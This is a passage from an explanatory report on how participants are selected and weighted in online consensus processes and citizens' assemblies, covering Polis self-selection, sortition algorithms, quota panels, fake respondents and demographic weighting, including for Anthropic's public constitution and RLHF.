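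This arrangement put self-selected online voters alongside a selected panel, but the published comparisons concern the assembly more than the online voters. Buzogány, Ehs and colleagues (2022) assessed the assembly's input, process and output in their *Evaluation Report of the Austrian Climate Citizens' Assembly*. According to *Climate assemblies*, the evaluation found that the assembly fulfilled its organisers' hopes of informing citizens, giving them a safe place for serious discussion and helping them to reach strong recommendations. These findings do not show that the online voters resembled the panel or the country. The Polis exports could be used to check this only if the conversations included statements about the voters' own characteristics.

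A direct test would have both bodies vote on the same statements before the panel begins its work. Any large gap between their votes would then be due mainly to who took part. If the panel votes only after several weekends of hearing from experts, a gap could also reflect what its members learned, and the two causes would be hard to separate.

Paice, who wrote the case study and worked on the project with Martin Rausch, says that the assembly's online public engagement in many ways did not work out as they had anticipated. The Computational Democracy Project says that a custom analysis certified that neither bots nor coordinated behaviour had intentionally biased the conversations. This check is useful, but it covers only manipulation and would not detect a skew caused by honest participants who care unusually strongly about the climate.

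### Uneven activity and duplicate identities

Some participants vote far more than others. Across 118 conversations, Gelauff found that the median participant cast 28 votes in their first session. At least a tenth cast a single vote, a quarter cast six or fewer, and the most active tenth cast 136 or more. Most participants have only one session, so a substantial share never reach the seven-vote minimum.

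Participants select themselves a second time inside the conversation, through how many statements they vote on. Each person can vote only once on a given statement, but active people vote on more statements and so make up a larger share of the votes on each. Suppose a conversation has 200 statements, a tenth of the participants vote on 136 of them, and everyone else votes on 28. The active tenth then casts about 35% of the votes on a typical statement. If 80% of them agree with it, compared with 50% of the others, agreement is 60% among the votes cast but 53% among all participants.

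Statement writing is concentrated among even fewer people. In Gelauff's data, 15.8% of participants submitted a statement. The Computational Democracy Project reports roughly ten voters for every person who writes a statement.

The number of participants is uncertain. Organisers can require people to log in, but the basic version of Polis is designed for easy access and recognises a participant by a browser cookie, a small file that a website stores on a device. Someone who deletes their cookies or switches from a phone to a laptop can appear as a new person, and two people who share a computer may appear as one. Some returning visitors may therefore be counted as new, so Gelauff's figure of about one participant in twelve returning for a second session may be too low.

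The same weakness makes it easy for one person to deliberately vote as several participants. Gelauff dropped only two of his 271 conversations over doubts about the votes' integrity, but this does not show that duplicates are rare, since a careful person voting from three devices would look like three ordinary participants. Paid survey panels also have a problem with false respondents.

A few duplicates can change a statement's GAC a great deal. In the earlier hypothetical, 76 of 80 people in the large group and 8 of 20 in the small one agreed with a statement, giving it a GAC of 0.38. If someone added ten false participants who voted like the small group on other statements but agreed with this one, the small group's tally would rise to 18 of 30. GAC would rise to 0.56, assuming the groups otherwise stayed the same. Adding the ten to the large group would barely change the score, so an attacker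 gains most by imitating the small group.

### The case for open entry

Once an open conversation is running, each additional participant costs the organiser almost nothing, whereas a survey company charges for each respondent. A community group that could never afford a national sample can therefore hear from hundreds of people within a week or two. The simple interface also lets people contribute without writing anything.

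Openness is also a good way to find ideas that few people have. Suppose one person in 10,000 knows about a particular flaw in a proposed law. A random panel of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. An open process with 33,000 participants would include about three on average. Self-selection, which biases estimates of public opinion, probably raises that number, because people who know about a flaw have a reason to take part.

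There is some evidence that participants contribute statements others support. Among statements with at least seven votes, Gelauff found that 84% of those written by participants won majority agreement, compared with 70% of the organisers' seed statements. However, moderators had already approved the participants' statements, and Polis usually shows popular statements more often. Majority agreement also doesn't show that a statement added a new idea, since a platitude can easily win a majority.

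The strongest argument for open invitations is that anyone a rule affects has a right to speak about it, and a better estimate of average opinion does not replace that right. A lottery would exclude nearly everyone who wants to object. If an organiser selects 1,000 people from 50 million, each person has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being heard. However, an open link gives this right mainly to people who hear about it, have internet access and can spare the time. That is a reason to advertise widely and offer other ways to take part, but not to abandon open invitations.

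However, a right to speak does not mean that the votes of those who speak should represent everyone else's. An organiser can let anyone propose statements and ask a separately selected sample to vote on them. Ideas and objections then come from the open stage, where self-selection does the least harm, and the estimate of public support comes from people who did not select themselves.

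## Random selection and quota panels

Organisers who want more control over who takes part can invite people by lottery, or pay a survey company to recruit a sample that matches the population on chosen traits. People can decline either kind of invitation, so some self-selection remains.

### The two-stage lottery

A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people who study a policy question, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers usually choose the members by lottery, or sortition. Ideally, they would draw the members straight from the population and all of them would turn up. In practice, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. A second lottery then draws the panel from the pool, subject to quotas, which are upper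 and lower limits on the number of members from each group. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

Random invitations require a list of the population. The Nordic countries have central registers. British and American organisers write to random households on postal lists. According to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025), these lists under-represent rural areas, Hispanic households and households that do not speak English, among others. In Germany, each municipality keeps its own register, and organisers must ask each one for access. The organisers of a national assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to people in at most 80 municipalities while giving every resident of Germany the same chance of receiving one.

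Survey statisticians would normally pick 80 municipalities with probability proportional to population and send 250 letters to each. But many municipalities will not release the addresses of more than about a tenth of their residents, so a village of 1,000 people could supply only 100. In a country of 80 million, 20,000 letters give each person a 1 in 4,000 chance of receiving one. To give the villagers that chance with only 100 letters, the organiser must pick the village with probability 1 in 400, instead of the 1 in 1,000 needed with 250 letters. Larger places must then receive more letters to keep the total at 20,000. Organisers had previously relaxed the limits on letters and municipalities. The algorithms of Gölz and colleagues find a lottery that meets all the conditions.

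### Why quotas make the chances unequal

In Winterthur, 37 of 300 invitations were accepted, or about one in eight. Low acceptance is harmful mainly because some people are more likely to accept than others. Flanigan and Volić (2026) note in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* that a panel drawn from the volunteers without quotas would probably be older and more educated than the population.

Suppose 35% of adults have a degree and an organiser invites 10,000 people at random. If 5% of the 3,500 graduates and 2% of the 6,500 others accept, the pool has 175 graduates and 130 others. Graduates make up 57% of this pool, so a simple draw of 40 people would select about 23 of them. To match the population, the panel should have 14 graduates and 26 others. Each graduate in the pool then has a 14/175 = 8% chance of selection, while everyone else has a 26/130 = 20% chance.

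Among everyone who received a letter, graduates and others have the same average chance of ending up on the panel: 5% × 8% = 0.4% for graduates, and 2% × 20% = 0.4% for others. The unequal lottery cancels out the unequal acceptance rates, though it may seem unfair to the graduates who volunteered. It also gives them a reason to hide their degrees, which would raise their chance of a seat from 8% to 20%. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) cites earlier work showing that very high or very low selection chances create incentives of this kind.

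The calculation is harder with several overlapping quotas. Suppose a panel of two is chosen from seven volunteers: two young women, three older men, one older woman and one young man. The panel must have one woman and one man, and one younger and one older member. Either young woman can sit with any of the three older men, giving six possible panels. The older woman can sit only with the young man, giving a seventh.

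If the organiser picks one of these seven panels at random, each young woman has a 43% chance of a seat and each older man 29%, but the older woman and the young man have only 14% each. The organiser could instead give that pair's panel a 25% chance and divide the remaining 75% evenly among the other six panels. Everyone would then have at least a 25% chance. This is the highest possible minimum, because each panel includes exactly one of the four older volunteers.

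### Algorithms for a fairer lottery

Flanigan and colleagues' LEXIMIN algorithm does the same for real pools. It makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. A real pool allows too many panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then adds the panel that would improve the lottery most, recalculates, and repeats. Once no new panel would improve the lottery, it is provably as fair as the quotas allow, and the organiser draws a panel from it.

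An earlier algorithm, LEGACY, chose members one at a time. At each step, it picked at random among the people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it left each person's overall chance uncontrolled. Flanigan and colleagues compared the two algorithms on the pools of ten real assemblies from six organisations in Europe and North America. Four of them show the range:

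| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest pool) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten assemblies, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. The exception was the MASS LBP assembly, whose quotas were easy to satisfy. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. Under LEXIMIN, the lowest chance any volunteer had was between 26% and 65% of the average, depending on the assembly, and no algorithm could have raised that minimum without breaking a quota.

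The improvement matters for coverage of viewpoints as well as fairness to volunteers. LEGACY gave people with particular combinations of traits a low chance of selection, so panel after panel could have missed any viewpoint concentrated among them. Organisers adopted the new methods quickly. The Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021, and Flanigan and Volić report that Panelot, a free website that hosts such tools, selected 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

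Two lotteries can give each person the same chance of selection but differ in who sits with whom. In the seven-person example, the organiser could get the same chances from a lottery over only five panels. The first young woman sits with the first older man (25%), the second young woman with the second older man (25%), either young woman with the third older man (12.5% each), and the older woman with the young man (25%). The first older man would never sit with the second young woman. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) criticises LEXIMIN and similar algorithms for producing lotteries over few panels, which can tie some people's selection closely to other people's.

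Their own algorithm, MAXENTROPY, gives every panel that satisfies the quotas an equal chance of being chosen. This is equivalent to drawing 40 names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a draw passes. Repeated drawing would take far too long, so the algorithm counts valid panels in groups and discards partial panels early if they cannot meet the quotas. It worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems and failed only where there were unusually many quotas.

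De Azevedo and Gölz also removed one category of quotas, such as age, and checked whether the resulting panels met those quotas anyway. MAXENTROPY's panels did so more often than those of LEXIMIN-type algorithms. This is encouraging for consensus processes, because an organiser never has quotas for every trait that affects opinion. But MAXENTROPY makes individual chances of selection less equal. In the seven-person example, choosing evenly among all panels gives the older woman a 14% chance instead of 25%. A second version of the algorithm avoids much of this trade-off by letting the organiser set target chances and then finding the most random lottery that delivers them.

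### When chosen people do not turn up

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined dropouts from three American and 22 Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at disproportionately high rates. Illness, a change of shift or a failed childcare arrangement can keep anyone away, and people with less money find such problems harder to solve.

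On the 40-person panel above, if 20% of the 26 members without degrees and 5% of the 14 graduates failed to attend, the panel would shrink to about 34 people. The share without degrees would fall only from 65% to 61%, but a group with two or three seats could disappear.

Organisers often keep alternates ready, but must choose them before they know who will drop out. Assos and colleagues estimate each member's chance of dropping out from past assemblies and simulate many possible sets of absences. They then choose the alternates who, on average, best restore the quotas. In tests on real data, this method gave better representation than organisers' usual methods, with fewer alternates.

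The method assumes that people drop out independently of one another. Gambhir and colleagues note that bad weather or a communication failure can keep many people away at once, and that the estimated chances of dropping out may be wrong. They also find that the earlier method often selects particular volunteers with certainty, which defeats the purpose of a lottery. Their alternative chooses a panel that should stay representative even under the worst pattern of absences within a set margin of error, while keeping each volunteer's chance of selection between two limits. Preparing for too much error tended to give worse results than preparing for too little.

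An online conversation similarly loses people when they leave before casting enough votes for the software to group them. Organisers could likewise invite extra people from groups that tend to leave early, but this would work only if the extra people thought like those who left.

### What quotas cannot repair

All these algorithms select from the pool, so none of them can seat a person who didn't respond to the invitation. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) is sceptical for this reason and says that organisers use quotas to "supposedly compensate" for a very unrepresentative group of volunteers. Gambhir and colleagues, who work on improving quotas, also say that the pool is usually highly self-selected on ideology as well as demographics.

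Some organisers also set quotas on political opinion. Assos and colleagues give the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. These quotas fix the balance between the groups but not who joins from each. Suppose half of each group trusts public institutions, and 4% of people who trust them accept an invitation, compared with 1% of everyone else. Four in five panel members will then trust public institutions, even if the quotas are met. If 70% of people who trust public institutions and 30% of those who don't favour a new regulator, support is 50% in the state but 62% on the panel.

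A low response rate allows much larger errors. If 3% of the people invited accept, and 80% of those who accept agree with a statement, agreement among everyone invited could be anywhere from 2.4% to 99.4%. Both extremes are unlikely, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the other 97%. Organizers could ask everyone one or two opinion questions on the reply form, whether or not they accept. This would provide some evidence about the people who don't take part, although many of them would ignore the form.

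Random invitations still have a clear advantage over an open link, because only invited people can join. A campaign group with 10,000 members in a country of 50 million would have about two members among 10,000 people invited at random, and emailing its whole membership could not raise that number. The organiser also knows how many people declined and, if the addresses come from a register, may know their age and sex, and so can see at least part of the skew in the pool.

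The method also works online and at scale. In 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs texted about 200,000 random phone numbers, inviting people to a virtual assembly on the integrity of online information. It chose around 450 of the volunteers to reflect the population, and they discussed the issue by video in groups of about ten. Fewer than one in 400 of the people contacted took part, though some volunteers were not selected. Random invitations avoided the open consultation's dependence on word of mouth, but participants still had to be willing to answer an official text message and spend hours discussing policy.

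### Quota samples from survey companies

A quota sample recruits from a commercial panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small payments, instead of inviting people at random. The panel company sends the survey to its members and closes each demographic category once it has enough people. Unlike in a two-stage lottery, nobody can state the chance that a given person would be invited, because most of the public never joined a panel.

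One advantage of payment is that people who answer surveys for money are less likely to take part because of the topic. With an open link, the main worry is that people join for that reason. Paid participants may differ from other people in having more spare time or less money, for example, but those differences may matter less for a vote on cycle lanes or chatbots.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project chose this method for the public's constitution. Huang and colleagues list the alternatives the team considered: social media advertisements, opinion pieces in the press, the team's own networks, and referrals starting from groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. The team decided that a national sample was a reasonable and manageable first step. They hired PureSpectrum, a survey company they had worked with before, to match the sample on age, gender, income and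 geography, but not race.

Huang and colleagues then gave up part of the advantage of paid recruitment by screening people on the topic. They asked people what topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and what news articles they had read in the past four months, and admitted only those who chose generative AI in answer to both questions. Someone who had used ChatGPT but had not talked about it recently would have failed the screen.

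Pew's figure of 58% is therefore a poor guide to how many would have passed. In the earlier example, 85% of those who passed agreed with a statement, compared with 60% of everyone else. If only 25% had passed, the overstatement would rise from about 10 points to 19.

The screen also changes what the demographic match means. If half of adults are under 50, and 40% of them would pass the screen compared with 15% of older adults, then people under 50 would make up 73% of everyone who could pass. A sample matched to the whole country would still be only half under 50. Its older members would come from the small minority of their age group who read and talk about generative AI, but they would represent the whole group.

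The sample most closely resembles Americans who follow generative AI, rebalanced to look like the country in age, gender, income and geography. No real population has this make-up. The difference from the general public is harmless if these people want much the same from a chatbot as everyone else does, but that seems a risky assumption because the screen selected people by their interest in the subject they then voted on.

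The researchers took that risk because their pilots had produced poor data, which other ways of explaining the topic to participants had not fixed. One entry began "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one" and continued similarly. Huang and colleagues attribute such entries to confusion in the earlier announcement but call them "spammy" in the later paper.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Confused participants are still members of the public with a claim to be heard, so it is better to teach them about the subject first. Huang and colleagues recommend more extensive education for communities with little exposure to AI. If people typed anything to collect a payment, the organiser should exclude them, but a test of interest in AI is an indirect way to find them and also turns away honest people who lack that interest. The pilot entry reads like the output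 of a phone's predictive keyboard, which suggests carelessness rather than confusion, but one example is not enough to tell.

Later descriptions of the sample vary in how much they claim. In the paper's ethics statement, Huang and colleagues say they want to avoid overly strong claims that their participants represent the will of the US public. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) said in its announcement that the project had asked "a representative group of 1,000 Americans", and did not mention the screen. The researchers also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid appearing to speak for particular groups. As a result, readers cannot tell from their analysis whether, for example, older participants agreed with the principles as much as younger ones did.

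### A second American sample

*Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, a set of slides by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, reports a study of another quota sample of more than 1,000 Americans, using Polis 2.0, a newer version of the platform. The study covered AI in general, including surveillance, jobs and deepfakes, rather than the behaviour of one chatbot. The slides compare the sample with the population on more traits than the constitution project could use, adding race and whether people live in rural, suburban or urban areas. They do not mention screening participants for familiarity with AI.

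| | Collective Constitutional AI | Polis 2.0 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 | More than 1,000 |
| Votes | 38,252 | 87,317 |
| Votes per person | About 38 | About 77 |
| Statements open to voting | 275 | About 1,150 |
| Share of vote matrix filled | At most 14% | About 7% |

Collecting more votes per person does not solve the problem of sparse votes if the number of statements grows faster. The Polis 2.0 study had about 150 seed statements and roughly 1,000 from participants, after moderators removed another 300. Each person cast twice as many votes as in the constitution project, but there were four times as many statements, so the vote matrix was half as full.

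Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that their sample had slightly too many Democrats and slightly too few people aged 18 to 24. The excess of Democrats remained even though the sample matched the country on gender, region and income, so matching on those traits does not guarantee political balance. The reported racial shares are hard to interpret because 63% white and 47% non-white add up to 110%. The white figure includes Hispanic people, so some participants may be counted in both categories.

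Polis divided the participants into groups of 773 and 273, with a higher share of Republicans in the smaller one. The groups total 1,046 people, but 87,317 votes at an average of 77 per person imply about 1,134 voters. The other 90 or so may have cast too few votes for the software to group them. Group-aware consensus (GAC) gives the groups equal weight, so a modest excess of Democrats matters less than whether the Republicans who joined are typical of their party, which cannot be determined by counting party members.

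### False participants

Paid panels attract people who want the payment without doing the work. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), Pew Research Center classed 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources as bogus, compared with about 1% in panels recruited at random from address lists. Most of the bogus respondents passed common checks, such as a question that tells people which answer to choose. They also tended to give positive answers whatever the question, so their errors did not cancel out.

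In Polis, a person like this might press "agree" every time. If 5% of participants did so, a statement that 2% of genuine participants support would appear to have nearly 7% support. Popular statements would change less, with true agreement of 80% rising to 81%, but small changes can matter near a cut-off. With two groups, if 5% of each always agreed, a statement's GAC would rise from about 0.71 to the 0.723 cut-off for the public's constitution. Anthropic removed invalid participants from the raw data, which reduces this risk to the extent that it could identify them.

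Language models have made fake respondents harder to identify. In a 2025 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an automated survey-taker, built on a language model, that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It could keep its answers consistent with an assigned age, income and political outlook, so someone running many copies could fill whichever demographic quotas were still open.

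Consensus processes are also vulnerable because participants write statements as well as vote on them. In 2023, a nonsensical entry revealed a careless participant. A language model would write a clear, relevant statement. A rule that people must vote on 30 statements before submitting one would barely slow it down, and a screening question about generative AI would not stop it. Matching the sample to the census does not protect against false participants, who can claim whatever traits the quotas require.

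Random invitations are a better defence. If the organiser sends each letter or text message to a known address or phone number and accepts one participant per invitation, a person with a thousand automated respondents cannot enter them all. An invited person could still let a chatbot vote in their place, and the organiser cannot tell from a text message who is holding the phone. Meeting participants by video, as Taiwan's assembly did, makes this harder, but it costs more and takes more of people's time, which may discourage some invitees.

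## Weighting the votes by demographic group

Before voting starts, quotas control who takes part. If a group still ends up with too few participants, the organiser can give its votes more weight afterwards, provided participants have stated the relevant traits.

### Three methods

**Post-stratification** divides the population into cells, such as age bands or combinations of age and sex. The organiser finds the agreement rate among participants in each cell, multiplies it by the cell's share of the target population, and adds up the results.

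Suppose adults under 30 are 20% of the population but only 50 of 1,000 participants. If 25 of those 50 agree with a statement, along with 760 of the other 950, raw agreement is 78.5%. Post-stratification weights each group's agreement rate by its share of the population, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 74%. Giving each young participant a weight of 200/50 = 4, and everyone else a weight of 800/950 ≈ 0.84, produces the same result.

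Post-stratification requires the population share of every cell. **Raking** requires only the totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on one trait, then does the same for the next trait. This usually disturbs the first match, so the procedure cycles through the traits until all of them fit. Suppose half of a population is male and 35% of people have degrees, but the sample has too many men and too many graduates:

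| Weighted count | Men with degrees | Men without | Women with degrees | Women without | Male | With degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 420 | 180 | 160 | 240 | 60% | 58% |
| After matching sex | 350 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 50% | 55% |
| After matching education | 223 | 217 | 127 | 433 | 44% | 35% |
| After repeating to the end | 243 | 257 | 107 | 393 | 50% | 35% |

*Bounding MrP* (2026) points out that an earlier method for estimating population tables stopped after the first round, which does not guarantee a match on every trait. Even the finished table can be wrong about combinations of traits. If men and women in the population are equally likely to have degrees, there should be 175 graduates of each sex, but raking produces 243 male graduates and 107 female graduates. The organiser can prevent this by also raking on the combination, if its population share is known.

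**Multilevel regression with post-stratification** (MRP) is designed for cells with very few participants. A statistical model estimates how each trait affects the chance of agreeing, and pulls estimates based on little data towards the average. The organiser then uses the model to predict the agreement rate in every cell, and weights the predictions by the cells' population shares. If both people in a two-person cell agree, the model still estimates agreement there at below 100%, because it also uses the answers of similar people in other cells.

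The best-known demonstration is a poll on the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analysed answers from 345,858 people, 93% of them male and 65% aged 18 to 29. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 cells, with an average of about two participants per cell. The day before the election, their MRP estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 percentage points of the result.

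This success is encouraging, but elections are an unusually favourable case. Besides demographics, the cells used party, ideology and vote in the previous election, which predict the next vote very well. The researchers took the cells' population shares from an exit poll of more than 100,000 voters, but no comparable source records how many Americans hold each general outlook on chatbots.

### What all three methods assume

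Weighting assumes that, within each cell, the people who took part think like those who did not. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) states this formally: given the traits used for weighting, answers must have the same distribution in the survey and the target population. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the population could appear in the survey.

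The first condition can fail even when the demographics are right. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox answers for demographics and then also for party affiliation. The second adjustment showed that the apparent movement in the poll came mostly from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates, rather than from people changing their minds. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, likewise reports that campaign events changed who answered more than how people intended to vote.

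For the same reason, weights for age or income could not have corrected for the screening questions used for the public's constitution for Claude.

### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few people's answers have a large influence on it. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

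In the example above, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 50 × 4² + 950 × 0.842² ≈ 1,474, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 1,474, or about 680. The margin of error for an evenly divided statement rises from 3.1 to 3.8 points. Estimates for the young participants alone are still based on 50 people, with a margin of about 14 points.

Kish's formula uses only the weights, not the answers, so it gives the same effective size for every statement. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* explains that this can mislead. If everyone under 30 agreed with a statement and everyone else disagreed, the weighted estimate would be exactly 20% no matter who had joined. The estimate would have no sampling error, but the formula would still give an effective size of 680.

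The loss of precision can be much larger. Giordano and colleagues reanalysed a Twitter survey of 4,364 women who had married men, 46% of whom said they had kept their surnames. Raking on age, education, state and decade of marriage reduced this to 26%, and MRP reduced it to 29%. Many of the raking weights were above 30. By the researchers' estimates of sampling error, the raked result was about as precise as a random sample of 430 women, and the MRP result about as precise as one of 800. The two methods share the assumption about people within a cell, so the similarity of their results does not prove the answer is right.

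### How well weighting works on paid samples

The most thorough test is by Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*. They bought more than 30,000 interviews from three online panel companies, all using the same demographic quotas, and compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. Before weighting, the average bias was 8.4 percentage points. Weighting on demographics reduced it to 7.6, and adding traits such as party, ideology and voter registration reduced it to 6 at best.

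The choice of traits mattered far more than the method. Complex methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points, while the political traits removed another 1.4 points of bias on average. Sample size hardly mattered, since raking on all the traits left a bias of 6.3 points whether there were 2,000 or 8,000 participants.

Weighting made some results less accurate. The samples contained too many poor people and too many highly educated people. Correcting for education gave more weight to people with less schooling, who also tend to have lower incomes, so the weighted sample became even poorer. Weighting to correct one trait can increase the error in measuring opinions related to another.

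A later test found errors of a similar size. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* used interviews from 2021 to compare three opt-in samples with three panels recruited at random from postal addresses. Pew weighted all six on 12 variables, including partisanship, religion and internet use. The average error was still 5.8 points for the opt-in samples, compared with 2.6 for the random panels. Google (2019) reported that weighting reduced the error of its own surveys by 10%, compared with 24% for Pew's.

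Much of the remaining error seems to come from people who answered carelessly or falsely. In the opt-in samples, 15% of adults under 30 and 19% of Hispanic adults said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the random panels. Weighting cannot correct a false answer and may multiply its effect. If 15% of the 50 young participants in the example answered this way, they would make up less than 1% of the sample but 3% of the weighted total.

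Demographic weighting would probably have changed little in Collective Constitutional AI, because the quotas had already served much the same purpose. Weighting on other traits, such as education and party, might have helped more if the organisers had recorded them.

### Where weights enter a consensus algorithm

An ordinary poll uses weights only to calculate percentages. A process like Polis could use weights at three points: when calculating a statement's overall agreement rate, when building the map and opinion groups, and when calculating the agreement rate within each group.

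Suppose 80 participants belong to Group A and 20 to Group B, but each group makes up half of the population. The organiser weights the votes so that each group has half of the total weight.

| | Agree in Group A | Agree in Group B | Raw agreement | Weighted agreement | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% | 0.27 |
| Statement Y | 70% | 80% | 72% | 75% | 0.56 |

Weighting the overall agreement rate reverses the majority ranking. Unsmoothed group-aware consensus (GAC) stays the same if everyone within a group has the same weight, because the weight cancels out of the group's agreement rate. For example, six agreements out of 20 is 30% whether each person counts once or 2.5 times.

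In practice, weights depend on traits such as age, and each opinion group contains people of different ages. Suppose Group B has five members under 30 with a weight of 2.5 and 15 older members with a weight of 0.5. One of the young members and 12 of the older ones agree with a statement. The raw rate is 13/20 = 65%, but the weighted rate is (2.5 + 6)/20 = 42.5%. If 90% of Group A agrees, weighting lowers GAC from 0.59 to 0.38. With these weights, one young member can move Group B's rate by 12.5 points instead of 5.

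Weighting can also distort smoothed estimates. If only one person has voted on a statement, and they agreed, the smoothed estimate is normally 2/3. If that vote had a weight of 4 and the organiser put the weighted count into the smoothing formula, the estimate would rise to 5/6, as though four people had agreed. The organiser can avoid this by rescaling the weights so that they add up to the actual number of voters on each statement in each group.

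Weights affect the map less predictably. To apply them, an organiser would count each person's votes in proportion to their weight when finding the directions of greatest variation. In the grouping step, the organiser would use a weighted average as the centre of each group.

Weighting could reveal a small camp. A statement that separates 4% of participants from the rest has a variance of 0.15, but raising that camp's weight to 20% of the total would increase the variance to 0.64. The camp would then be more likely to form its own group, which would change the GAC of every statement. But weights for age help only if the camp's members are concentrated in an under-represented age band. Otherwise, the weights can enlarge some other difference that correlates with age.

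Whether to weight the map also depends on its purpose. An unweighted map accurately shows participants where they stand among the people who are voting. A claim about the public's main divisions would require a weighted map and some evidence that the extra weight had not created the groups.

### Cells with no votes

Sparse votes make weighting harder, because every statement has a different set of voters. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on at most 14% of the statements on average. At that rate, 50 young participants would cast seven votes on a typical statement. If weighting made the group count for 20% of the total, each of those votes would move the statement's overall agreement rate by almost three percentage points.

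Weights that balance the whole sample do not balance the voters on each statement. If only three of the 50 young participants voted on a statement, along with 133 older ones, the young would have about 10% of the weighted total instead of 20%. The organiser could recalculate the weights for that statement, but each of the three would then need a weight of more than nine.

Smaller groups may cast no votes on some statements. If ten participants each voted on a random 14% of statements, the group would have no votes on about 22% of them, or about 60 of the 275. The 240 combinations of gender, age, income and region described earlier would have about four participants each, and each combination would have no votes on more than half of the statements.

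The usual remedy is to merge cells. When raking on combinations of traits, Pew Research Center combined age bands and education levels and reduced race to white and non-white, partly to avoid empty cells. But the merged groups may disagree, in which case the result depends on which members voted. MRP can estimate opinion in an empty cell from similar people, though Mercer and colleagues note that it needs a separate model for each question. For the constitution, that would have required 275 models, most based on about 140 votes or fewer.

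### Weighting the feedback that trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which responses are better. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested weighting by examining whether a model would follow the public's constitution better if those people were demographically closer to US adults.

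Sana and colleagues drew their raters from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models that includes each rater's demographics. After cleaning, the dataset contained 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people. They set quotas for seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category could deviate from its US share by up to 10% of that share, and the largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members. They then used LEXIMIN, a lottery algorithm for citizens' assemblies, to give each rater a chance of selection.

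The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "Hard Panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the "Soft Panel", they kept all the raters and weighted each person by their chance of selection. People from scarce groups have a higher chance of selection, so their comparisons get more weight. The researchers prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw.

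They compared both with a model trained on every PRISM comparison without weights, a model trained on a subset that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the US, and the original model without this training. They used Llama models of three sizes and gave every trained model the same number of updates.

For the evaluation, GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, wrote 40 questions for each of the constitution's 75 clauses. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers shuffled each time, for a total of 15,000 rankings. The scores below are for the largest model, which earns four points for each first place and none for each last place.

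| Training | Raters | Comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | None | None | 1.49 |

The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes and under six ways of combining the rankings. The Hard Panel model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons. The Soft Panel model, which is the direct test of weighting, beat the unweighted model in only 52.0% (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). Its advantage in average score grew from 0.038 at the smallest size to 0.076 at the largest.

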